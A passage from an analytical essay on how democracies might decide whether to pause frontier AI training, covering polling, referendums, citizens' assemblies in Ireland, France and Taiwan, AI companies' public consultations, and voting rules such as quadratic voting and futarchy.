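No country has held a referendum on pausing AI, so polls are the closest evidence. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed in late September thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8% too slowly. The firm Data for Progress polled likely voters on the Sanders–Casar bill to pause AI and found 68% in favour and 25% against, with majorities of both parties in favour, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

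The 68% were backing both the bill's pause and its permanent ban on superintelligence, and respondents who wanted only one of the two could not say so. They also could not have read the bill, because its sponsors had not yet published the text.

Other polls suggest that many people want things that could conflict. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Poll respondents can endorse both views, but many would have to choose between them if a ballot proposed halting American training regardless of what China did. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) found that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach, but voters split almost evenly between the industry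 (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%) as overseers.

Support can also fall sharply during a campaign. In September 2012, a poll found that about 61% of Californian voters favoured compulsory labels on genetically modified food. Food and seed companies spent roughly $46 million opposing the measure, warning of higher grocery prices, and in November it failed with 48.6% of the vote. AI companies could afford to spend far more. The data-centre measures show that a popular restriction can survive heavy spending, but voters could see that issue in their electricity bills, and they can't observe the danger from a training run in the same way.

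### Voters who know little

Few people will study how to test an AI system before voting, and for most people it would be a poor use of time because one vote almost never changes the result. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia, 1992) adds poorly informed voters to Romer and Rosenthal's model. If voters know the default but not exactly what the proposal would do, and receive no further information, the proposer no longer needs to compromise and can offer its own favourite policy. Voters may then accept a policy they would have rejected if they had understood it.

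Lupia also showed how easily obtained information can help voters. A voter who learns from a reliable source whether a proposal is stricter or looser than the present rules can often vote as she would have with full knowledge. She can also infer something about the size of the change from the proposer's willingness to pay for a campaign, since nobody would spend heavily on a trivial change. In *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Lupia tested the idea on five competing Californian ballot measures about car insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like the best-informed voters.

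Shortcuts of this kind are harder to find on AI. Drivers could assume that insurers wanted higher premiums, but if OpenAI supported a limit on training, voters might conclude that the danger was real, that the limit was too weak to matter, or that it would hurt rivals more than OpenAI. Party labels also help less than usual, since 39% of adults in Labow's survey trusted neither party to handle AI well. Persuasive AI systems could also make misleading cues easy to produce.

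### Strong feelings and outvoted minorities

Majority rule counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. If 51% would slightly prefer to continue training and 49% are terrified of it, training continues. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, Americans who called AI bad for society tended to feel more strongly than those who called it good. Overall, 57% called it bad, including 17% who called it extremely bad, while 42% called it good, including only 2% who called it extremely good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

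Elections already give strong feelings some extra weight, because people who care more are more likely to vote, donate and collect signatures. Quadratic voting would do this more systematically by letting people use a limited number of votes on the issues they care about most. But a person can be passionate and wrong, and anyone can claim to feel strongly if they don't have to give anything up to do so.

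A majority can also choose a policy that mainly harms a minority. In 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters banned new minarets, a restriction that fell almost entirely on Muslims, who made up about 5% of the population. A halt on AI could similarly harm people with rare diseases if it delayed research on their treatments, while continued training could put people in a few occupations out of work. Constitutional rights and courts can forbid the worst results, and a government can compensate those who lose. Defenders of majority rule add that today's losers may win the next vote, but a later win would not help someone who had already died waiting for a drug.

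Legal protection also tends to help minorities with good lawyers, and in Urbana the minority with the strongest legal position is a property developer. Requiring a larger majority would help only minorities that prefer the default.

### Cloud Voting

In *Cloud Voting*, Gersbach and Kolleck (2026) propose letting turnout determine whether citizens or parliament decide. For a yes-or-no question, a lottery picks a panel of citizens, who can choose whether to take part. The majority of those who do makes a recommendation, and parliament makes its own. Which recommendation becomes policy depends on how many citizens took part, under a rule written into the constitution beforehand.

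In a hypothetical example, a country draws 1,000 citizens and sets a turnout threshold of 400. If 550 of them vote on a pause, their majority decides. If only 250 vote, parliament decides. The reasoning is that people are more willing to inform themselves about a question that strongly affects them, and informed people are more likely to vote. High turnout is therefore a sign that the issue is important and that the citizens' recommendation is reliable.

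A single turnout threshold is best if parliament has little or no bias. If parliament is so biased that it ignores the evidence on every issue, the citizens should always decide. A parliament with a moderate bias towards the AI industry might follow that bias on minor questions but follow the evidence when the stakes were high enough. Higher turnout would then suggest that both parliament's and the citizens' recommendations were improving, and the best rule might switch authority between them more than once as turnout rises. To choose the right rule, the constitution's drafters would have to know roughly how biased future parliaments will be, and they would probably disagree about that more than about AI.

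Gersbach and Kolleck assume that all citizens want the same thing and differ only in what they know. This assumption is a better fit for a dispute over whether a pause would reduce the risk than for one over how much risk is worth taking. They also assume that people do not change their behaviour in response to the rule, and do not claim that it would work as well if they did. In the example above, suppose 250 panel members want a pause and 200 want to continue. If all 450 vote, the pause wins. But if parliament is known to favour continuing, 60 opponents of the pause can stay at home, which lowers turnout to 390 and leaves the decision to parliament. Something like this happened in Italy in 2005, when a referendum on loosening the law on fertility treatment and embryo research needed a turnout of 50%. Catholic bishops urged people to abstain, and only about 26% voted.

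### Power before and after the ballot

| Power | Austria, 1978 | Swiss initiatives | Ohio's local measures | Cloud Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Parliament | Campaigners with 100,000 signatures | Petitioners and councils | Outside the model |
| Supplying the evidence | Government, industry and opponents | Government and both campaigns | Developers, officials and residents | Citizens inform themselves; parliament has its own information |
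| Choosing | Voters | Voters | Voters | Citizen panel or parliament, depending on turnout |
| Blocking | Voters, by rejecting the law | A majority of cantons | Clerks and courts | Nobody has an additional veto |
| Carrying out | Parliament and the plant's owners | Government and parliament | City officials | Outside the model |

A national vote on halting AI would take the decision away from the companies but leave them much of their influence over the evidence. Whoever writes the question might gain the most, especially if the default is extreme and nobody else can propose an alternative. The Swiss approach limits this advantage by letting campaigners make proposals and by holding separate votes on a moratorium and a ban. But an agency would still judge the results of the safety test, and Swiss voters who disagreed with its judgment would need another 100,000 signatures to get a new vote.

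## Should randomly selected citizens decide?

Most voters in a referendum on AI would have little reason to study the question. In a citizens' assembly, perhaps 100 people chosen by lottery, a method known as sortition, hear evidence for several weekends before they vote. DemNext's *AI governance* reports that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had counted almost 600 of these bodies by November 2021. Nearly all of them were advisory, and someone else made the decision.

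### From the invitation to the official response

Suppose a government wants an assembly's view on whether to halt AI training runs that use more than 10²⁵ operations. It writes the question, sets a budget and a deadline, and hires an organiser with no stake in the answer.

The organiser sends out invitations at random. Climate Assembly UK, which six committees of the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, wrote to 30,000 addresses, and about 1,700 people volunteered. A second lottery picked 110 of them. It was stratified, meaning that it used quotas to match the members to the population in age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. The organisers also set quotas for how worried people were about climate change, so that environmentalists would not dominate the assembly.

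Members then learn about the subject. Ireland's assembly on abortion met for five weekends in 2016 and 2017. It heard doctors, lawyers and campaigners from both sides, and the public sent in more than 12,000 submissions. Between talks, members sit at small tables to discuss what they have heard, and a facilitator stops anyone from dominating. They draft recommendations, often with a lawyer's help, and vote on them. Finally the government replies, and most countries have no law on what the reply must contain.

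### What the lottery guarantees

If a group makes up a share *s* of the population, the probability that a simple random draw of *n* people includes none of its members is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a 2% minority and 100 seats, this is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The formula from Condorcet's jury theorem gives the probability that a majority of the assembly shares the population's majority view, with *p* now standing for the share of people who hold that view.

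| Members drawn at random | Chance that a 2% minority has no member | Chance that a view held by 55% has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 150 | 5% | 87% |
| 500 | Less than 0.01% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 99.9% |

A random assembly of 100 would fail to reflect a 55% majority nearly one time in five, before any discussion. A larger assembly helps much less when the public is closely divided. If 51% of the population favours a pause, an assembly of 1,000 has a majority for it only about 73% of the time.

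Stratification ensures that minorities are included if the organisers think to set quotas for them. A quota can guarantee two seats in 100 to a 2% minority, though those two people can sit at only two of the discussion tables. But quotas do little to make the members' opinions match the public's. Suppose half the population is young, and 70% of the young and 40% of the old want a pause, or 55% overall. A purely random draw of 100 members has an 82% chance of producing a majority for the pause. Reserving 50 seats for each age group raises that chance only to 83%, because people of the same age still disagree.

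A bigger danger is that volunteers differ from everyone else. Suppose 40% of a country wants a pause, and 6% of those people accept the invitation, compared with 3% of the rest. Of every 1,000 people invited, 24 supporters and 18 others volunteer, so supporters make up 40% of the country but 57% of the pool. An assembly of 100 drawn from that pool has a majority for the pause about 91% of the time, and a larger assembly would be even more likely to misrepresent public opinion. Quotas for people's existing views on AI, like the British quotas for climate concern, would correct this, but someone has to choose the survey question used to sort people.

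Quotas also make the lottery less equal, because volunteers from groups that seldom volunteer are much more likely to get a seat. In 2021, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues published a method that keeps volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.

Someone also has to run the lottery honestly. In 2018 Ireland's assembly found that a recruiter had signed up seven replacement members through friends and relatives instead of knocking on doors. The seven had joined after the votes on abortion, so they did not affect that result.

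### The case for choosing by lot

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued since *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a diverse group can make better decisions than a group of the most able individuals. She relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, according to which randomly chosen problem-solvers, under certain conditions, beat a team of the best ones because the best tend to think alike and get stuck at the same point. Nobody knows in advance which perspectives will matter for a decision about AI, so selecting people by lottery is a reasonable way to gather them.

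The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions already contain nearly all of its conclusion. One is that everyone can recognise a better solution once someone points it out. That is plausible for a puzzle, but much less so for the claim that a safety test misses the most dangerous behaviour.

The argument from incentives seems stronger. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the pro-assembly organisation DemNext, points out in Denizen's podcast *Citizens' Assemblies* that members can't seek re-election. They therefore have no campaign for donors or lobbyists to fund. The AI industry could spend heavily on an election, but it can't know which assembly members to lobby until the lottery has taken place. After that, organisers still have to protect members from gifts and job offers, and voters can't punish a member who accepts one.

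*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) draws on a worldwide tradition of public participation that includes New England town meetings and Indian village assemblies. Those meetings are open to anyone who turns up, so they support the claim that ordinary people can make policy more than the claim that a lottery should choose them. Tang was Taiwan's first digital affairs minister.

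In September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed that the pace of development be set by a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang believe that companies and countries would prefer to slow down together if each could trust the others to do it, which requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would help with verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators' word would reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

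A randomly selected group of citizens is a good candidate for deciding what level of danger is acceptable, because no company or government can fill it with supporters in advance. It is less suited to checking whether a laboratory in the United States or China has kept its promises, which requires inspectors with access to the computers. It would also be hard to keep the assembly independent of governments, since somebody has to pay for it and either country's government could stop its own citizens from attending.

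Landemore herself doubts that there is time for a full global assembly. A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), she suggested starting with a quick consultation through the companies' chatbots and adding assemblies later.

### A council to choose AI constitutions

Kevin Frazier's proposal is narrower and could probably start sooner. AI companies write documents, often called constitutions, that set out the values and rules their models should follow. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans approve three of these constitutions. Members would train for three months and then serve for two years. Companies could ignore the council, but only a model trained on one of the approved constitutions could qualify for federal contracts.

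The council would select constitutions rather than write them. AI companies, non-profits and universities could submit candidates, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would analyse the submissions and study how models trained on each one behaved. CAISI could also call the council back to consider amendments if AI capabilities changed.

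The plan has a real incentive, and Frazier expects few companies to give up government business. But CAISI would probably also compile and vet the training materials, with contributions from experts in government and industry. A president who controlled CAISI would therefore have considerable influence over what the members knew. Companies could also submit several constitutions that differed on minor points but were the same on whatever mattered most to the companies. The signature route is the main protection against this, and it would work better if the council could reject every candidate constitution and ask for more.

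A constitution governs how a model behaves once a company has decided to build it. The council could insist that models refuse to help make weapons, but it would have no say in whether a company trained a more powerful model.

### Ireland

Ireland has the best-known record, because several of its assemblies led to referendums. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 mixed 66 randomly selected citizens with 33 politicians. In 2013, 79% of its members voted for same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. The assembly on abortion had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee reviewed the assembly's report, and in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

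The last two figures are similar but not directly comparable, so they don't prove, as admirers sometimes claim, that 99 people can stand in for a nation. Voters were deciding whether to repeal the ban, and the closer comparison is with the 87% of the assembly who had wanted to change that part of the constitution. It is fairer to conclude that the members reached a position that many politicians had thought too liberal for the country, and that most voters accepted repeal.

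The record since then is worse. In 2021, an assembly on gender equality recommended that Ireland replace the constitution's reference to women's duties in the home and oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care. The government proposed weaker wording, under which the state would "strive" to support it. In March 2024, 73.9% of voters rejected that amendment, and 67.7% rejected another on the definition of the family. Nobody can know whether the assembly's own wording would have done better.

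The government also decides which recommendations reach the voters. The Convention voted narrowly to lower the voting age to 16, and the government at first promised a referendum but never held it.

### France's 149 proposals

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020. Its 150 members had to find ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". President Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They made 149 proposals, of which he immediately rejected three, including a 4% tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

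How many of the rest survived depends on how one counts proposals that were changed. The environmental news site Reporterre calculated in March 2021 that the government had taken up only about 10% unchanged, while *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of sortition, claims that more than 60% are now policy. Both sources have a point of view, but both figures could be roughly right. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law that parliament passed in July 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. That proposal could be counted as either adopted or gutted.

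At their last session, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had followed their proposals. There was no referendum, because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording of a climate amendment to the constitution. Macron had promised more than he could deliver alone, since a president can't oblige parliament to pass a text unchanged. Officials who set up an assembly on AI would do better to promise only what they can deliver without other people's votes.

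### The Global Assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly applied the method to the whole world. Its organisers drew 100 places at random, weighted by population, and local groups recruited candidates near each one. A second lottery chose one person per place. The members met online for 11 weeks in late 2021 to discuss how humanity could deal with the climate crisis fairly and effectively, and issued a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

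No government had promised to respond, and the declaration had little visible effect on the negotiations. An evaluation by Nicole Curato and colleagues (2023) also found that speakers had to pause for interpreters, who lacked time to convey nuance, and that English speakers had easier access to the information. The evaluators suggested that the assembly's question encouraged members to think more about cutting emissions than about adapting to a hotter climate, a focus that may have suited richer participants.

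The assembly did show that organisers can recruit members worldwide and keep them talking for weeks. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a more lasting global assembly was being set up. Its first subject was again the climate, though Patel and Wilson hoped it would turn to AI.

### Assemblies on AI

Taiwan has come closest to turning an assembly's views on AI into law. In March 2024 the digital ministry, then under Tang, wanted to know how to deal with online scam advertisements that used deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated videos. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers and, Tang recalls, chose 447 of the people who replied to match the wider population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten, with software to keep time and prompt quiet members. A group could put forward a proposal only if all its members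 could accept it.

The final package included checks on advertisers' identities and liability for platforms. Tang says more than 85% of the members were happy with it and the others could accept it. Tang also says the law came two months after the assembly, but the legislature passed its main anti-fraud act in July, nearly four months after the members met. According to Tang, official sources show that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025. That claim comes from the minister who ran the exercise, and better policing or a change in the criminals' methods may explain some of the fall.

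Requiring everyone at a table to consent works well for proposals on fraud, which hardly anyone defends, but it would work less well for a proposal to halt AI. If 5% of people would refuse a proposal, about 60% of random tables of ten would include none of them. If 20% would refuse, that falls to 11%, or about five of Taiwan's 44 tables. Discussion can persuade some objectors, but Tang observes that the most drastic proposals never win a table's consent, and when a proposal to pause AI training fails, training continues.

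Later exercises have had less definite results. About 150 randomly selected Europeans spent three months on a panel on democracy, with AI as one of several topics, and made 23 recommendations. The Commission said these would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, records that citizens' assemblies in Canada recommended a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more openness about how algorithms make decisions. Tang notes that California is running a public deliberation on AI's effect on work.

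Nobody has yet held an official assembly on whether to pause frontier AI. A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It launched a white paper in Geneva in July 2026 and later sent recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The UN has not promised to act on what any assembly decides.

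### What the companies asked the public

AI companies have consulted far more people than governments have. Few of these consultations were full citizens' assemblies, since many participants answered questions alone and never met.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | A research model, and later one principle in Claude's constitution |
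| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways of collecting public input | Prototypes |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in 19 countries | How models should answer difficult requests | Small changes to its rules for model behaviour |
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | Advice |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | How AI chatbots should treat their users | Advice |

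Anthropic's exercise produced the clearest evidence that public input can improve a model. Landemore reports that the model trained on the public's principles was less biased in some areas than the one trained on the company's own. Anthropic did not sell the public's version, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model itself.

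In 2025 Anthropic also had an AI system interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Because everyone in the sample already used the product, interviewing more users could not have shown the company what non-users thought.

Landemore advised OpenAI's grant programme and is disappointed that it did far less than a company with OpenAI's reach could. In 2023 OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, also surveyed about 1,000 Americans. Tang concluded from the results that nobody wanted OpenAI to keep adjusting its systems for everyone in private. Meta's forums, run with researchers at Stanford, were the most like an assembly because participants discussed the questions in small groups online, but Meta had not promised to adopt their recommendations.

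DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* calls the companies' efforts "promising, but constrained". The tightest constraint was the choice of subject. Participants could say how a chatbot should behave, but no company asked them the more consequential questions of whether it should train the next one and how much risk it could take in doing so.

Company money may also have shaped the debate about democracy itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes sortition and deliberation as the dominant approach in research on AI and democracy, and notes that AI laboratories have funded such work. A company has an obvious reason to prefer a group that reports and then disbands to a trade union or campaign that can still follow up on its demands a year later.

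### Why should everyone else accept the result?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies the power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they did not choose and can't remove. Supporters answer that the members resemble the public, but deliberation is supposed to change the members' minds. Suppose 45% of them favour a pause when they arrive and 70% when they leave, while the public, which has heard none of the evidence, stays at 45%. The members still resemble the public in age and income, but no longer in their views. A citizen who opposes the pause can't tell whether the evidence would have changed her mind too, or whether the members it persuaded already had different values from hers.

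Citizens already obey judges and regulators whose reasoning they never follow, and a jury can send someone to prison in the public's name. Lafont's argument holds up fairly well against this comparison, because a convicted person can appeal and voters can replace the politicians who appoint a regulator. A binding assembly on AI would need a similar check, such as a second assembly that could reopen the question or a right for parliament to publicly overrule the assembly's decision.

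Another answer is to leave the final decision to voters. In 2004 a randomly selected assembly in British Columbia voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. The following year 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% required. Surveys found that many supporters knew little about the new system but trusted the assembly because its members were ordinary people. These voters deferred to the assembly no more blindly than others defer to a party or a newspaper. Voters can also reject the advice of randomly selected citizens. In Oregon, panels of such citizens study some ballot measures and publish a page of findings for other voters. In 2010 one panel opposed a measure on longer prison sentences by 21 to 3, but voters passed it with 57%.

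Lafont does not object to assemblies that challenge officials or alert the public to a neglected problem. Tang claims that assemblies of 1,000 and of 10,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions, but concedes that most people would never be invited. To address this, Tang suggests open local meetings that contribute knowledge to the assembly. These would let people outside the assembly influence its members, but not hold them to account.

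### Can the organiser steer the result?

The organiser can influence an assembly through the question it sets, as the Global Assembly's critics argued. If the government asks how long a pause should last, members who want no pause have nothing to vote for. One safeguard is to let citizens set the agenda. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 people who have served in earlier assemblies chooses the topics for new ones. Another safeguard is to let members add options. The French convention's members put a shorter working week to a vote and rejected it, which suggests that they did not simply approve every proposal.

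Invited experts can have even more influence, because members start out knowing little. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the risk of extinction from AI at about eight times the median superforecaster's figure. An assembly that heard only from the specialists would probably reach a different conclusion from one that heard only from the superforecasters, and its members might never know what they had missed. From 1987, Denmark's consensus conferences brought small panels of citizens together to judge new technologies, and let them write the questions and help choose who answered them. Giving members this control works best when outside critics can also see the briefing and object to gaps in it before the members vote.

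AI companies hold much of the evidence, so an assembly considering a halt would need more than a balanced set of speakers. Like an expert panel, it would need access to the companies' unpublished tests, or at least help from a regulator that has that access.

### When officials ignore the answer

The French and corporate examples show how easily the people who convene an assembly can set its work aside. The Belgian system makes this harder because parliament has to debate the recommendations with the citizens and give reasons for rejecting any. The system would be close to L2 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale if the law also specified the permitted grounds for rejection.

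A stronger commitment protects the members' work, but it also strengthens Lafont's objection, since people who never took part would have less chance to overturn a result they dislike. A referendum afterwards addresses both problems, because officials can't quietly drop the proposal and all voters, not just the 100 assembly members, make the decision. But well-funded opponents can then campaign to persuade voters who haven't heard the evidence.

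### The five powers under sortition

| Power | Ireland's abortion assembly | France's climate convention | Taiwan's deepfake assembly | Frazier's council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Parliament | Prime minister | Digital ministry, with ideas from the public | Those who submit constitutions |
| Supplying the evidence | Experts chosen by the organisers; campaigners; the public | The organisers' experts and invited speakers | Digital ministry | CAISI, with government and industry experts |
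| Choosing | Voters | Government and parliament | Legislature | The council |
| Blocking | Parliament, by not calling a referendum | President and parliament | Legislature | Developers, by giving up federal contracts |
| Carrying out | Parliament and the health service | Ministries | Regulators and platforms | Developers and federal purchasers |

Frazier's plan is the only one in which the randomly selected members would make the choice themselves, and they would choose among texts written by other people. An official assembly on a pause would take some power over the decision from AI companies, but much of that power would go to whoever wrote the question and picked the witnesses.

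Companies might welcome such an assembly at first because it could delay limits on their work. Ireland's citizens' assembly spent five months on abortion, and voters decided a year later. If a government convened an assembly on AI and imposed no limit in the meantime, companies would keep training models until it reported, and ministers could answer complaints by saying the public was already considering the matter. An assembly could avoid this by meeting before a crisis and setting the limits within which officials may act, as *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) proposes.

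## Can other voting rules and prediction markets do better?

Even a well-informed citizens' assembly normally ends with an ordinary vote, which ignores how strongly its members feel. Many voting rules also reward people for pretending to want something they don't. Researchers in mechanism design look for rules that reduce both problems. Two of the field's best-known proposals are quadratic voting and futarchy.

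### Why honesty doesn't always pay

Suppose 100 legislators each vote for one of three policies on frontier AI, and the policy with the most votes wins.

| Legislators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Continue | Pause | Ban |
| 35 | Pause | Ban | Continue |
| 25 | Ban | Pause | Continue |

If everyone votes honestly, continuing wins with 40 votes. But if the 25 who want a ban misreport their preference and vote for a pause, the pause wins with 60 votes, and they get their second choice instead of their third.

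Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that changing how votes are counted can't fully prevent strategic voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, provided that at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. Under any such rule, either the same voter always dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Arrow's theorem, by contrast, is about whether a group's ranking can be consistent, even if every voter is honest.

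One way to prevent strategic voting is to offer only two options, since nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between them. But whoever removes the third option then has a good deal of power. The legislature could instead draw one of its 100 ballots at random and adopt the policy on it. Members would again have no reason to lie, but a permanent ban would have a 25% chance of winning even though 75 of them prefer something else.

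Gibbard also proved a broader result that covers voting with grades, points or credits. If there are more than two possible outcomes and no dictator, a person's best vote sometimes depends on how they expect others to vote. Quadratic voting can therefore reduce the rewards of strategic voting but not eliminate them.

### Paying more for each extra vote

Under quadratic voting, *n* votes on one question cost *n*² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second costs 3 more and the third 5 more. In general, the *n*th vote costs

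*n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1.

Let *b* be the value in credits of one more vote to a voter. It depends on how much she cares about the result and how likely she thinks one vote is to change it. Her gain from buying *n* votes is *bn* − *n*², so she should keep buying until the next vote costs more than *b*. If she could buy fractions of a vote, she would stop at *n* = *b*/2. Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes.

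This result comes from setting the price at the square of the number of votes. At a flat price of one credit per vote, anyone with *b* above 1 would spend all their credits. If *n* votes cost *n*³ credits, a voter who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes.

Suppose nine members of a committee vote on whether to pause training.

| Position | Members | Value of one more vote (*b*) | Votes each | Credits each | Total votes |
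|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Pause | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Continuing would win a head count 6 to 3, but it loses here 6 to 9 because the three who want a pause each care three times as much as each of the other six.

A quadratic vote on AI in the United States might well favour restrictions more than a referendum would, because AI's critics there tend to feel more strongly than its supporters. But if the three committee members have misread a safety test, quadratic voting gives their mistake more weight.

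### Collusion, money and credits

Because each extra vote takes more credits than the last, voters also have an incentive to cheat. One person with 16 credits can buy 4 votes, but if she gives one credit each to 16 people who vote as she asks, she gets 16 votes. With 10,000 credits she could buy 100 votes alone or 10,000 through helpers. A company could do this with its employees, and a campaign with its members. An organiser therefore has to check that each voter is a real person and prevent people from trading credits. A secret ballot also helps, because a buyer can't see whether the seller voted as agreed.

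Charging real money would let voters weigh the decision against everything else they could buy, but it would also give the rich more votes. Suppose a nurse and an investor care equally about a pause, but the investor is so much richer that she would give up $100 as readily as the nurse would give up $1. The investor will buy 100 times as many votes, even though they will cost her 10,000 times as much in total.

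Most trials have avoided this by giving everyone the same number of credits, which are worthless outside the vote. But equal credits work only if there are several questions. In a single referendum on halting AI, people with 100 credits each would have no reason to save any, so everyone would cast 10 votes and the result would match a head count. Quadratic voting with equal credits can measure how much a person cares about AI compared with the other questions on the ballot, but not whether she cares more than her neighbour.

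### Colorado and Taiwan

Colorado's legislature ran one of the first political trials of quadratic voting in 2019, when more than 100 bills costing over $120 million were competing for $40 million. The year before, each Democrat in the House could vote for 15 bills, which produced a "big blob" of similar totals, according to Representative Chris Hansen. He replaced this with an anonymous quadratic vote among the Democrats. A bill on the pay gap between men and women came first, The Colorado Sun reports. Hansen thought the results showed more clearly what members cared about, but he conceded that many of the bills would "undoubtedly" have received money anyway. Party leaders still settled the final list and funded some bills that had ranked low.

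Members also seem to have voted strategically. Two of the session's most important measures, on sports betting and tax refunds, received relatively few votes. Hansen believes his colleagues knew these would be funded anyway and saved their votes for other bills. If he is right, the totals did not show how much members cared about those two measures. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, and one of their budget leaders thought this was a simpler way to reach a similar outcome. Nobody can say which method worked better, because the two groups had different members and preferences.

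By 2021 the practice had spread to every Democratic legislator, each with 100 credits to spend, according to Colorado Politics' *Quadratic voting or how General Assembly Democrats decide what to fund* (2021). Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022. State agencies tried the method too. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes a group of ten public and private agencies that considered 19 proposals and strongly supported a new behavioural health agency, which the governor then endorsed. RadicalxChange promotes quadratic voting and supplied the software, so it is not a neutral source, but it does report that the governor's office did not adopt some of the other results.

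In January 2024 a judge ordered Colorado's legislature to stop using anonymous quadratic voting. Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) calls quadratic voting useful and lawful in itself, but finds that the secret polls broke the state's open meetings law. RadicalxChange had destroyed the individual ballots after adding them up, so citizens could not find out what their representatives had prioritized. Democrats had been using the system since 2019, according to KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024).

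Hansen valued anonymity because it let members resist pressure, but the court thought voters needed to know how members had voted to hold them to account. If legislators voted publicly on AI in this way, a lobbyist could check whether they had spent their credits as promised. Ordinary citizens can keep their ballots secret because they don't represent anyone who needs to hold them to account.

Taiwan's government uses quadratic voting in its Presidential Hackathon, a yearly competition for projects that improve public services. It adopted the method in 2019, according to Tang and Peng's *"Quadratic Voting" and "Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax"* (2019). PDIS, the government's innovation lab, explains in *You make a wish, the whole people are "willing to"* that voters get a fixed number of points. Tang says that more than 200 projects enter each year and that the vote helps narrow them to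 20. Five teams eventually win. The 2019 winners included Loan Alert and Angels of the Aged (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *President Tsai attends Presidential Hackathon award ceremony*, 2019).

Tang says that voters back five or more projects on average, so most see at least one of their choices reach the top 20, and that they feel no need to vote strategically. The claim about strategic voting is doubtful as a general rule, since anyone who thinks a popular project is certain to qualify can save points by ignoring it, as Colorado's legislators apparently did. It is also much easier to satisfy people when 20 projects can succeed than in a vote on whether to halt AI training, where one side loses.

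### Betting on a pause

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes separating what people want from what they believe. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and officials would calculate it after the fact. Anyone could bet on how a proposed policy would affect that measure. The policy would become law if bettors clearly expected it to raise welfare.

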